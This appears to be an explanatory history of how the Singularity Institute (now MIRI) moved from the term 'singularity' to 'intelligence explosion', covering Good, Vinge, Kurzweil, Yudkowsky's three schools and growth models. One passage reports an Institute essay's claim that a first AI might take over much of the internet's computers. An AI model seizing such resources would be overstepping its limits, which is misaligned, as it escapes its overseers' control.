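# How the Singularity Institute moved from "singularity" to "intelligence explosion", 2007–2013

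## The two terms and the Institute before 2007

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American nonprofit organisation whose staff studied the dangers and possible benefits of machines more intelligent than people. Three people founded it in 2000, and it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 30 January 2013. In the years before the name change, its staff moved from the word "Singularity" to an older phrase, "intelligence explosion", which the British statistician I. J. Good had introduced in 1965. The common explanation is that they wanted more credibility, because "singularity" had come to suggest the inventor Ray Kurzweil and his charts of accelerating technology, while Good's phrase sounded more sober. The Institute gave a different reason when it announced its new name. To judge between the two explanations, one has to know what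 each term meant and how the Institute's original meaning of "Singularity" differed from Kurzweil's.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. The passage that later writers quote is about what would happen next. It has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
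2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.

Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

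The steps include no trend in technology and no date. Good did think it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Nobody did, but the argument doesn't depend on that forecast, because it only concerns what follows once the machine exists.

Good's argument has a gap. If each machine designs a better successor, but each improvement is half the size of the one before, all three steps of the argument hold. Yet the total improvement never exceeds twice the first one, so there is no intelligence explosion. Good assumed that the gains would not shrink like this. The Institute returned to the question in 2013.

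The idea is somewhat older than the phrase. Luke Muehlhauser, who joined the Institute as an intern in April 2011 and became its executive director that November, compiled a history of such arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). It cites Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and Good's 1959 description of the mechanism.

### Where "singularity" came from

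In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example by growing without limit. The use of the word for human history goes back at least to Ulam (1958). In this obituary, *John von Neumann*, Ulam remembered a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Later writers credit von Neumann with the word, but Ulam's sentence leaves open which of the two men used it. They were talking about the pace of change in general, not about machine intelligence.

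Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave "singularity" another sense in *Omni* magazine in 1983. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached a kind of singularity, as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Physicists' models fail at the centre of a black hole, and a forecaster's models similarly fail once the future contains minds smarter than the forecaster, because the forecaster cannot work out what such minds would think of doing. This made it very hard for a novelist to write a believable story about the far future.

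Vinge gave his fullest statement ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge used a technology curve only to estimate the date. Computer hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades, and largely on that basis he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

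Vinge also quoted both of his predecessors and sided with Good, who he said had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He also described a future with the hardware but no Singularity, in which nobody manages to automate the design work that further progress needs, the performance curves level off, and people have extremely powerful computers that never wake up.

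Still, Vinge began the body of the paper with the acceleration of technological progress, called the event a point where "our old models must be discarded", and borrowed the idea of a runaway growth in intelligence from Good. Over the next decade, different readers took each of these three ideas to be the meaning of "singularity".

### What the Institute meant by it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known founder, was twenty when it began and had already described the organisation he wanted. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence" and proposed to bring it about with a "seed AI". This program would start out less intelligent than a person, but it could redesign itself and then use the intelligence it gained to redesign itself again.

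The plan called for building the AI by 2010 at the latest, and by 2005 if possible. Yudkowsky set these deadlines because he thought that nanotechnology might destroy humanity and wanted the AI to arrive first. He wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it".

Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 27 July 2000 as the founding date and names Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) as the other two founders. The Institute's tax filings up to 2006 gave its mission as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI with benevolent goals. The Institute received its tax exemption in the spring of 2001, and Yudkowsky (2001) announced it to a mailing list on 8 April in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*. His longer notice, *Singularity Institute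 receives tax-exempt status*, gave the long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by building the seed AI. Of the senses of "singularity" then in use, "implement" fits only the creation of a mind, because an engineer can't implement a point on a graph of technological progress.

The Institute's website used the term in the same sense. A blogger copied out its definition in April 2004, and the wording is preserved in Nova's *The Singularity Institute*. The "Singularity" was the point at which humanity would become able to create smarter-than-human intelligence, perhaps by enhancing the brain, linking brains directly to computers, or building AI. The name was an analogy with Vinge's black hole. The effect would then snowball, since the first smarter minds could create still smarter ones. The definition's only indication of timing is "the next few years or decades", and it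 includes no doubling time or curve.

A longer explanation survives in *What is the Singularity?* (2010), an unsigned copy on another blog. The text is very probably the Institute's own introductory page, and probably Yudkowsky's work, because LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists an essay with that title among his writings and the text refers to another of his papers as "our" paper. It again defines the Singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Further down, the author brings up curves when mentioning Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of silicon doubles about every eighteen months, but mainly to argue with them.

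The author notes that some people expected the critical moment to come a few years after the first human-level AI, when Moore's Law had made such minds two or four times as fast. The author replies that the first AI would not have to wait for better chips. It might buy, rent or take over a large share of the computers on the internet, gaining hundreds or thousands of times the computing power used to make it.

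The author's other argument is from evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and by the essay's figures the two genomes are 98.4 per cent alike. The remaining 1.6 per cent of three billion base pairs is 48 million pairs, or twelve million bytes at two bits a pair. If so small a change was enough to produce human intelligence, exponential growth in hardware cannot be the only factor.

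One passage in *What is the Singularity?* doesn't fit well with the Institute's later choice of "intelligence explosion". It identifies the "key moment" as the rise of smarter-than-human intelligence, not recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI improves itself and the improved system carries out the next round. By this definition, a single mind well beyond the human range "would represent a Singularity" even if it never improved anything. Good's term "intelligence explosion" refers to runaway self-improvement, which the early Institute treated as a likely consequence of the Singularity. The term was therefore close to the original meaning of "Singularity" but not synonymous with it.

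Yudkowsky was defending that meaning before the Institute existed. In March 2000 the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* printed a letter from him, which he reposted the following year under his Institute signature. In *Re: What is the singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2001) objected to a columnist who had defined the Singularity by the rapid pace of change and by graphs of processing power. He replied that the word "really means" the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of prediction.

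Yudkowsky also explained how the confusion had arisen and admitted a small part in it. He and others had "half-seriously" speculated that computing speeds double every two years while people do the research. Once AIs running on those computers took over the research, the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and the curve has a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Yudkowsky thought people had then begun to apply the word to any futuristic graph that runs to infinity, such as a curve for world population that does so in 2029 and has nothing to do with intelligence.

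Much later, Yudkowsky wrote on his personal website that "Singularity" had "a much narrower meaning" when the Institute began and had since picked up "unsavory connotations". (The passage uses the organisation's new name, so at least its present form dates from 2013 or later.) His account accurately describes what the founders meant by the word, but it is doubtful as a description of general usage. In his letter four months before the founding, he had conceded that people "often" used the word for accelerating change, so the name was already ambiguous when the founders chose it. He also credited Vinge in the letter with the first use in futurism and left out Ulam, whose 1958 sentence is only about acceleration.

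### Kurzweil and the Summits

Within a few years the other meaning was much better known. In February 2001 Kurzweil's website published *What is the Singularity?*, an introduction by the futurist John Smart. Smart (2001) defined the event by the rate of technological change, which in 20 to 140 years would become "effectively instantaneous" from the standpoint of present-day people. He rejected Vinge's 1983 claim that whatever came afterwards must be incomprehensible to them.

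In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected it around 2045. Superhuman AI is part of his account, but his argument rests mainly on exponential trends. The second chapter sets out a "Law of Accelerating Returns", of which Moore's Law is one instance, and looks for similar patterns in DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications and the internet.

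The Institute did much to link itself with this better-known Singularity. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and a year later the investor Peter Thiel, who had just matched $100,000 of donations, joined its board of advisers. The first Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford University, took place on 13 May 2006, with Kurzweil among the speakers. According to Timelines, the Institute then held a Summit every year, in San Francisco (2007 and 2010), San Jose (2008) and New York (2009 and 2011), and it held its last in October 2012, before selling the event. For most of those years the Summit was probably the Institute's most visible activity, and it presented the word "Singularity" to audiences who were likely to have met it in Kurzweil's book.

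The programmes went beyond Kurzweil's ideas. Emerson (2007), the Institute's executive director, announced the second Summit in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. The theme was "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity". His list of 17 confirmed speakers included the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, but not Kurzweil. He set them questions about self-improving AI and how to prepare for it, and described the Institute's field as "safe advanced AI".

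*Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of the Wikipedia article that a blogger posted that April, lists Kurzweil as one of the Institute's directors. Wikipedia is weak evidence for a seat on a board, and it doesn't show how much influence he had there. Looser ties are easier to establish. His website, KurzweilAI, passed on the Institute's news, for example in *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007).

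A second organisation with "Singularity" in its name then made matters worse. Gelles (2009) reported the launch of Singularity University, a school for futurists backed by Google and NASA, at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. Kurzweil, the man most people associated with the word, was to head it, and Singularity University's *Ray Kurzweil* gives his titles as co-founder and chancellor. The university was entirely separate from the Institute but was in the same region.

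Even well-informed people confused Yudkowsky's views with Kurzweil's. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 and recalled in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* having taken him for a disciple of Kurzweil. This is one man's recollection, but Horgan was a professional who had prepared for the interview, and a casual reader was more likely to make the same mistake.

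Good's phrase was already in use inside the Institute. *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), an April post on the blog Documenting the Coming Singularity, links to a video of Yudkowsky's Singularity Summit talk, "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion". Given the post's date, this must have been the Stanford summit. In the talk, Yudkowsky credited Good and described the cycle in which an AI makes itself smarter and then uses the gain to do so again. He gave it more than a year before Horgan mistook him for a follower of Kurzweil. Later in 2007 he began to separate the meanings of "singularity" in print.

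## The 2007 division into three schools

Yudkowsky published his division of the subject on the Institute's blog on 30 September 2007, under the title *Three Major Singularity Schools*. He had presented it three weeks earlier at the Singularity Summit of 8–9 September, in a talk listed on MIRI's page of recorded talks, *Singularity Summit*, as "Introducing the 'Singularity': Three Major Schools of Thought". Bailey (2007) reported on the talk in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, an article for the magazine *Reason* dated 11 September. He named all three schools and quoted Yudkowsky's conclusion: "They don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other." In the blog post, Yudkowsky added that the boldest versions of the three views conflict. Bailey's article does not show whether Yudkowsky also told the Summit audience this.

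Yudkowsky told some 600 people at the 2007 conference that Kurzweil's view of the Singularity was one of three. The setting was a little awkward because, according to MIRI, Kurzweil had founded the conference in 2006 with the Institute and Peter Thiel, and he joined the 2007 event by video link.

### What each school claims

In the post, Yudkowsky (2007) gave every school a modest "core claim", an ambitious "strong claim" and a short list of advocates.

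The core claim of the accelerating change school is that people intuitively expect change to be linear, with about as much in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes. But technological advances speed up further advances, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a new technology such as AI will arrive. Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil and John Smart as advocates and added Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, with a question mark.

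According to the event horizon school, human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, but technology will soon improve on them, through AI or through direct links between brains and computers. The core claim is that the resulting future will differ in kind from the present and be far weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do without being equally smart, so the future after the creation of such minds is "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky gave the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who knew where it would move would have to play chess at its level. He listed only Vinge as an advocate.

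The intelligence explosion school starts from the observation that intelligence is the source of technology. Its core claim is that using technology to improve intelligence therefore creates a feedback loop. People with brain–computer interfaces, for example, would probably use their improved minds to design better interfaces. According to the strong claim, the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress then moves at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and produces superintelligence before reaching any physical limit. Progress need not follow a smooth exponential curve. Yudkowsky listed Good and himself as the advocates.

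Yudkowsky also described and rejected a fourth meaning. He gave the name "Apocalyptism" to the impression, picked up from a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity, that "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing is going to happen" and that those who expect it have a geek religion. He didn't count the "inflection point" as a school either. In this older definition, from a group of technological optimists called the Extropians, the Singularity was the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky objected that a school of thought needs premises and a conclusion, and that a definition by itself gives nobody a reason to care about the moment it picks out.

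The post is also evidence about why the institute later changed terms. Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three schools together into "Singularity paste", which is a complaint about clarity. He found Apocalyptism even more annoying, which is at least partly a complaint about ridicule. But he didn't propose giving up the word "singularity".

The Institute defined the singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. In the 2007 scheme, this is a premise shared by the event horizon and intelligence explosion schools, but not the main claim of any of the three. By siding with Good, Yudkowsky shifted the emphasis from the arrival of a smarter mind to what it would do next.

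### Whether the claims agree

The core claims support one another. If technology builds on itself, smarter-than-human minds may arrive sooner than linear intuition suggests. Those minds can then speed technology up further, and a world they shape is likely to be strange. But the support is loose, as Yudkowsky told the Summit. Good's argument, for example, does not depend on a trend, so it would still hold if technology turned out to have advanced at a constant pace all along.

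An exchange at the same Summit shows how independent the schools are. According to Bailey, Peter Norvig pointed out that world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century, and that life expectancy was not accelerating either. Kurzweil replied that he was mostly projecting information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in products. A basic iMac cost $1,149 in 2007, while a far weaker Apple II had cost about $7,800 in 2007 dollars thirty years earlier.

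The outcome of this dispute has no bearing on whether a machine could design a better machine. The dispute also shows that the word "accelerating" is ambiguous. Steady growth of 1.6 per cent a year is already exponential, doubling about every 44 years, so Norvig's figures are compatible with a smooth exponential curve. They count only against the further idea that the percentage itself is rising.

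Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, later made the point in general terms in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010). He noted that historical data on growth can probably neither support nor refute the idea of an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Such data bear on singularities that grow out of a long process already under way. Showing that Kurzweil chose his data points badly therefore does not weaken Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

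Yudkowsky wrote that the strong claims "tend to" contradict each other. He needed the qualification because a forecast from a curve contradicts the event horizon claim only if it concerns the time after smarter-than-human minds exist. Vinge had combined the two in 1993, when he used the trend in computer hardware to estimate when such minds would arrive but thought humans would struggle to foresee what followed.

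Smooth curves and an intelligence explosion conflict over pace, but a small change in one assumption can separate them. Sandberg used a simple equation for the growth of knowledge, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the amount of knowledge, X′ is its rate of growth, g is a constant, and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential and continues forever, but if φ is even slightly above 1, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date.

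Kurzweil's own model lies between these cases. In it, knowledge speeds up technology, technology adds to knowledge, and the available computing resources grow exponentially on their own. This produces "double exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially but the curve stays finite at every date. Sandberg saw no reason why computing resources shouldn't also respond to the growth of knowledge. If they did, the curve would reach infinity at a definite date, and forecasters couldn't extend it any further.

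Yudkowsky did not explain the conflict between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, though it is the sharpest conflict among the three schools. The strong claim about an intelligence explosion is a forecast that superhuman minds will improve themselves quickly. Nobody can make that forecast if nothing about superhuman minds can be predicted.

The Institute's work depended on which of these was right. In a five-minute introduction to the Singularity, also written in 2007 for a small conference, Yudkowsky described his research as the study of stable goals in AI that modifies itself, so that its builders would "have some idea of what will happen". An organisation with that aim couldn't accept that the future was absolutely unpredictable. The chess example doesn't require this conclusion, since a spectator who has no idea where Deep Blue will move next can still predict that it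 will win, because they know the machine's goal.

This gave the Institute a reason unrelated to reputation to prefer Good's argument. Yudkowsky's five-minute talk fits that reading, since he explained the Singularity entirely through Good's feedback loop, without Kurzweil's curves or Vinge's limit on prediction.

### The year 2099

To show how the strong claims conflict, Yudkowsky imagined someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Suppose, for example, that such an AI arrives in 2040 and computing power doubles every two years until then.

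A forecaster of the accelerating change school simply continues the curve. The 59 years from 2040 to 2099 contain 29.5 doublings, so a computer bought in 2099 will be about 760 million (2^29.5) times as powerful as one that cost the same in 2040.

A strict follower of the event horizon school gives no number, because a human forecaster can't assign even rough odds to what the minds in charge after 2040 will do. They might build computers of that kind, build something better, or have lost interest in computers altogether.

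A believer in the strong intelligence explosion also has no figure for 2099, but rejects 760 million for a different reason. The two-year doubling time reflects how fast human engineers work. Once machines take over the engineering, there is no reason for that pace to continue, and progress will probably have reached its physical limits long before 2099.

If the three forecasters keep to their core claims, they no longer disagree. All three can accept that the world will probably change much more between 2040 and 2099 than between 1981 and 2040.

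### Why a speed explosion is not an intelligence explosion

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers analysed these arguments and called the calculation in Yudkowsky's letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* a "speed explosion". In that calculation, AIs design the chips they run on, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, and the series ends after four years. In the example above, that end point is 2044.

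The model must fail well before 2044, because its last doublings come too quickly for any factory to turn out a new generation of chips. After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and less than a day and a half of the four years is left. With less than a fifth of a second left, they reach 760 million times their starting speed, which the steady curve gives for 2099.

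The blogger Tim Tyler made this objection in general form in an undated talk, *Against The Singularity*. He argued that progress depends on experiments and the ability to change the physical world as well as on thinking, and that robots don't double in ability every two years. If making each generation of chips took six months, however fast its designers thought, the interval between doublings would shrink towards six months and stay there. Growth would then follow a steeper exponential curve with no limit point. Tyler also noted that chip designers already rely heavily on computers, so today's growth rate includes part of the feedback.

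Chalmers traced the speed explosion to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Solomonoff's version is more careful about money, and Sandberg put it into numbers. Let C be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines of roughly human ability, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending on AI, at a rate R, adds to the community, and a larger community makes computing cheaper faster:

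C′ = Rx and (log x)′ = AC

The constant A sets the initial pace. If C and x both start at 1 and computing power per dollar at first doubles every four years, C becomes infinite in four to five years when R is 1. With a tenth of the spending, this takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth, a little over 21. Cutting spending by 99 per cent therefore delays the mathematical singularity by only about 17 years.

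No machine in these equations becomes cleverer than a person. The machines become cheaper and more numerous, just as Chalmers's chip designers become faster. A speed explosion therefore isn't yet an intelligence explosion. At the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky pointed out that a mind running a million times as fast as a human brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. This would be an enormous advantage, but an ordinary person could have reached the same conclusions in a year.

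Vinge had drawn the same distinction in 1993. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human's but faster, and doubted that speed alone would ever produce strong superhumanity. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

A speed explosion turns into an intelligence explosion only if the fast minds use their extra time to design minds that think better. Chalmers held that either process could happen without the other, but he also described a case in which both occur: each generation is twice as fast as the one before and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent as at the start. The speed figure has a clear meaning, but nobody has a scale on which one mind can be measured as 2.6 times as intelligent as another.

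### Whether the advocates belong to their schools

Later summaries often reduced Yudkowsky's lists to one name for each school. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, pairs accelerating change with Kurzweil, the event horizon with Vinge and the intelligence explosion with Good. Of the three, Good fits his school best, although he wrote about machines and Yudkowsky extended the loop to include enhanced human brains.

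Vinge fits the "event horizon" school badly. In 2011 a commenter on a draft of the Institute's FAQ pointed out that Vinge's 1993 essay never mentions black holes or event horizons. Vinge wrote there of "an opaque wall across the future" that science-fiction writers had run into. His comparison with a black hole comes from the 1983 magazine piece and refers to the centre of the black hole, not its horizon. The difference matters to physicists, who can calculate what happens to an object as it crosses an event horizon.

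The 1993 essay differs from the event horizon school in substance as well as wording. In it, Vinge twice identified the "essence" of the Singularity, once as superhumanity and once as the "intellectual runaway", but neither time as the failure of prediction. Sandberg judged Vinge's main passage on growth to be a restatement of Good's model.

Vinge also didn't think that the future was absolutely unpredictable. He wrote that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about strongly superhuman minds, and he guessed that such minds might exchange thoughts at very high bandwidth and copy or merge parts of themselves. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) stated the point more cautiously, saying that what lies beyond a singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before" and that nothing there need become infinite.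 This is close to the event horizon school's core claim and much weaker than its strong claim. Yudkowsky assigned people to schools and not to particular claims, though, so he never said outright that Vinge held the strong version.

Kurzweil also fits more than one school. Yudkowsky placed him in the accelerating change school, as most readers would, but in *The Singularity Is Near* Kurzweil also wrote about machines that redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, and he compared the singularity to an event horizon that is hard to see past. He thought people could still reach useful conclusions about the far side, much as physicists do about the inside of a black hole. Tyler illustrated the idea of a prediction horizon in his talk with a clip of Kurzweil, not of Vinge.

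The schools therefore describe arguments better than people. This is a limited objection to the typology, since Yudkowsky's complaint was that people mixed the arguments together. But it weakens the idea that there were three camps and the Institute only had to join one.

Yudkowsky ended the post by asking which meaning came first, and answered that it was Vinge's event horizon. That is a fair reading of the 1983 piece, if one leaves aside the conversation that Ulam remembered. It is also a concession, because Yudkowsky's letter of 2000 had treated the rise of smarter minds and the breakdown of prediction as a single meaning. By 2007 he had separated the two ideas, credited Vinge with the word's original meaning, and endorsed a thesis that was already called the "intelligence explosion".

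### Other ways to divide the subject

The three-way division was not entirely new. Sandberg credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noting the main groupings in 1998. Bostrom had distinguished near-vertical technological growth, the creation of superintelligence, and unpredictability. The Institute's official definition would fall under the second heading, superintelligence, which Yudkowsky replaced with the feedback loop.

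Sandberg himself found nine meanings in the literature. Most of them appear somewhere in Yudkowsky's post, but not always as a school.

| Sandberg's meaning | Proponents he named | Place in the 2007 post |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil, Smart | A school |
| Self-improving technology | Gary Flake | Part of the core claim of accelerating change |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | A school |
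| Emergence of superintelligence | The Singularity Institute | A premise of two schools |
| Prediction horizon | Vinge | A school |
| Phase transition to a new form of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen | Absent |
| Complexity disaster | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West | Absent |
| Inflection point | The Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis | Rejected |
| Infinite progress | Almost nobody | Absent |

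In 2010, Sandberg listed nine meanings of "singularity", with Yudkowsky and the Institute in different rows. He took Yudkowsky's meaning from his writings and the Institute's from its website, and the two still didn't match. When he reduced the nine meanings to three main groups, he merged these two into an "intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence". *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg 2011) has a shorter version of the list, which keeps the emergence of superintelligence as a separate meaning but names no proponent for it.

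Sandberg's survey presents a stronger case for the inflection point than Yudkowsky's post does. If the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, and each becomes harder to find as fewer remain, then knowledge follows an S-shaped curve, X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is everything that can be known and r sets the pace. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, when X is half of K. This argument has premises and a conclusion, which Yudkowsky said the definition lacked. Modis fitted such a curve to a list of turning points in the history of the universe and placed the present about halfway up. These data are weak support, however, because Kurzweil plotted the same turning points and found a rate of change that doubles every ten years.

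Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity" by how strict they were. The loose sense is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, which combines two of Yudkowsky's schools. The strict sense is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers himself used what he called the core sense, an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. So an academic philosopher could look at the same confusion, settle on the same idea as Yudkowsky and still call it "the singularity", without having to adopt Good's phrase.

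Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) instead arranged *Singularity Hypotheses*, the first large academic collection on the subject, by who becomes superintelligent. Its list of contents, *Essays & Commentary*, has one part on artificial superintelligence, another on the concerns it raises, a third on "posthuman" superintelligence, meaning enhanced or copied human minds, and a last part for sceptics. Their overview describes the singularity as an event or phase, perhaps brought about by accelerating progress in fields such as AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, that will radically change human civilisation.

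This arrangement splits the intelligence explosion school in two. A chapter from the Institute on the intelligence explosion opens the discussion of machines, while David Pearce's "The Biointelligence Explosion" opens the part on posthumans. Yudkowsky's core claim covers both, since he started from people with brain–computer interfaces. His division is better for telling a trend from a feedback loop, but the editors' is more useful to a reader who wants to know what to prepare for, because a self-improving program and a population of enhanced people would raise very different problems.

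The economist Robin Hanson is the hardest to fit into the 2007 scheme. He estimated world output over the past two million years and found that a few periods of steady exponential growth fitted the figures well. Sandberg reports that, in Hanson's results, the economy doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Each transition was fast compared with the previous doubling time. Hanson suggested that another transition might come this century.

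The farming economy grew about 246 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 144 times as fast as the farming economy. A similar jump would cut the economy's doubling time to between nine and sixteen days. The hunting economy doubled about nine times in two million years. If the new growth mode also lasted for nine doublings, it would end within five months. So if it began in 2040, another might follow within a year, and 2099 would be too many modes away to predict from this pattern.

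Sandberg classed Hanson's growth modes under accelerating change, phase transition and inflection point. The first label is doubtful, as Sandberg partly conceded when he noted that the roughly constant growth rate within each mode contradicts the claim that innovation has been speeding up recently. A forecaster who extended the industrial curve would also miss the next jump. Hanson doesn't belong to the event horizon school either, since he uses ordinary economics to predict what happens beyond the horizon.

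Hanson doesn't need an intelligence explosion either. In his separate model of an economy with intelligent machines, growth is at least ten times as fast because factories can produce workers on demand, while people take years to grow up. The model leaves out any acceleration in technological progress and doesn't require the machines to get smarter. "Phase transition" is the meaning on Sandberg's list that best describes Hanson's view, and none of Yudkowsky's three schools covers it.

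It is unclear how much the growth modes prove, because the pattern contains only two completed jumps. Bostrom began *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), with the same sequence and immediately said that he placed little weight on it.

Tyler thought that Hanson had made matters worse by calling the farming and industrial revolutions singularities, when historians already had the word "revolution". More broadly, he thought that none of the meanings justified the term. Exponential growth isn't singular, since mice in a pile of grain also multiply exponentially. A prediction horizon recedes as people approach it, and better data and computers may push it further away. He accepted the intelligence explosion as a reasonable concept, though he thought it had already begun, because computers were helping to write software and design their successors.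 But he saw no need to call it a singularity, since it "already has a perfectly good name".

Tyler gave the talk after Singularity University had opened, and he mentioned both it and the Singularity Institute. He said that his assessment of institutions' credibility plummeted whenever he saw them associating themselves with the singularity, and he advised enthusiasts to drop the word to protect their own credibility. His advice shows that at least one person who took Good's idea seriously thought the name made people respect the Institute less. But he was an outside critic, so it isn't evidence of why the Institute later acted as it did.

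## Rewriting the public explanations, 2007 to 2013

Yudkowsky separated three meanings of "singularity" in a 2007 post, but he and his colleagues still had to explain their work to people who hadn't read it. Several of their introductions survive in more than one version. Some revisions changed the argument, while others only replaced one word with another.

### "Forget the word"

Yudkowsky gives the bluntest advice on his personal website, where he complains that the word "Singularity" has "unsavory connotations" and then writes, "So forget the word; here's the issue". He doesn't list the connotations, but he does write that the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's Law, so graphs of computing power were probably part of the trouble. He is complaining both that the word has lost its narrow meaning, which causes misunderstanding, and that it has a bad reputation, which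 extends to the people who use it.

He then explains that human beings have been the smartest minds around since the species arose, and that technology will soon (on a historical scale) break that upper bound. He next introduces Good's phrase, "intelligence explosion", as the name for the self-improvement that could follow. The Institute's early definition also distinguished the creation of a smarter mind from runaway self-improvement.

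The third step is that a mind that can modify itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want that now. The goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself may therefore determine the future. Accelerating change could not replace self-improvement in this argument, because a growth curve has no goals to preserve.

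The passage is hard to date, but its present wording includes the name MIRI and so is no older than 2013. The page lists the three-schools post of September 2007, yet it also describes a book that came out in 2007 as "now supposed to come out in late 2006". The page evidently contains text from different years, and the advice to forget the word may be years older than the name MIRI. The passage is good evidence of what Yudkowsky was willing to tell readers in 2013, but weak evidence of what he thought in 2007. He also didn't fully follow the advice himself, since the page still offers a "5-Minute Singularity Intro".

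### The FAQ

Muehlhauser was using both "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" by the summer of 2011. He built *IntelligenceExplosion.com* as a landing page for the latter concept, modelled on Nick Bostrom's pages about other topics, and promised to keep it up to date as he did his "Singularity FAQ". MIRI (2011), then the Singularity Institute, announced the site on 7 August as an easy introduction "for laymen and researchers alike".

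Later that year, probably in November, Muehlhauser asked for comments on a draft answer to the question "What is the Singularity?", intended for an FAQ about Friendly AI. An index of posts on the discussion site LessWrong (2011) dates a companion draft, on nanotechnology, to the evening of 22 November. Fifteen minutes after posting the companion draft, he posted part of an "Intelligence Explosion analysis". He did not reserve Good's phrase for serious analysis, since he also used it on the landing page, which was for the public.

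The draft took its three meanings of "the Singularity" from the 2007 post and reversed their order, with the intelligence explosion first and accelerating change last. Newcomers could tell from the new order which meaning mattered most to the Institute, though they were still asking about "the Singularity".

Muehlhauser also changed two of the meanings. He wrote that Vinge saw the arrival of superintelligence as a horizon beyond which humans "cannot model the future". Yudkowsky had never quite attributed this strong event horizon claim to Vinge, and Vinge's own essay doesn't support it.

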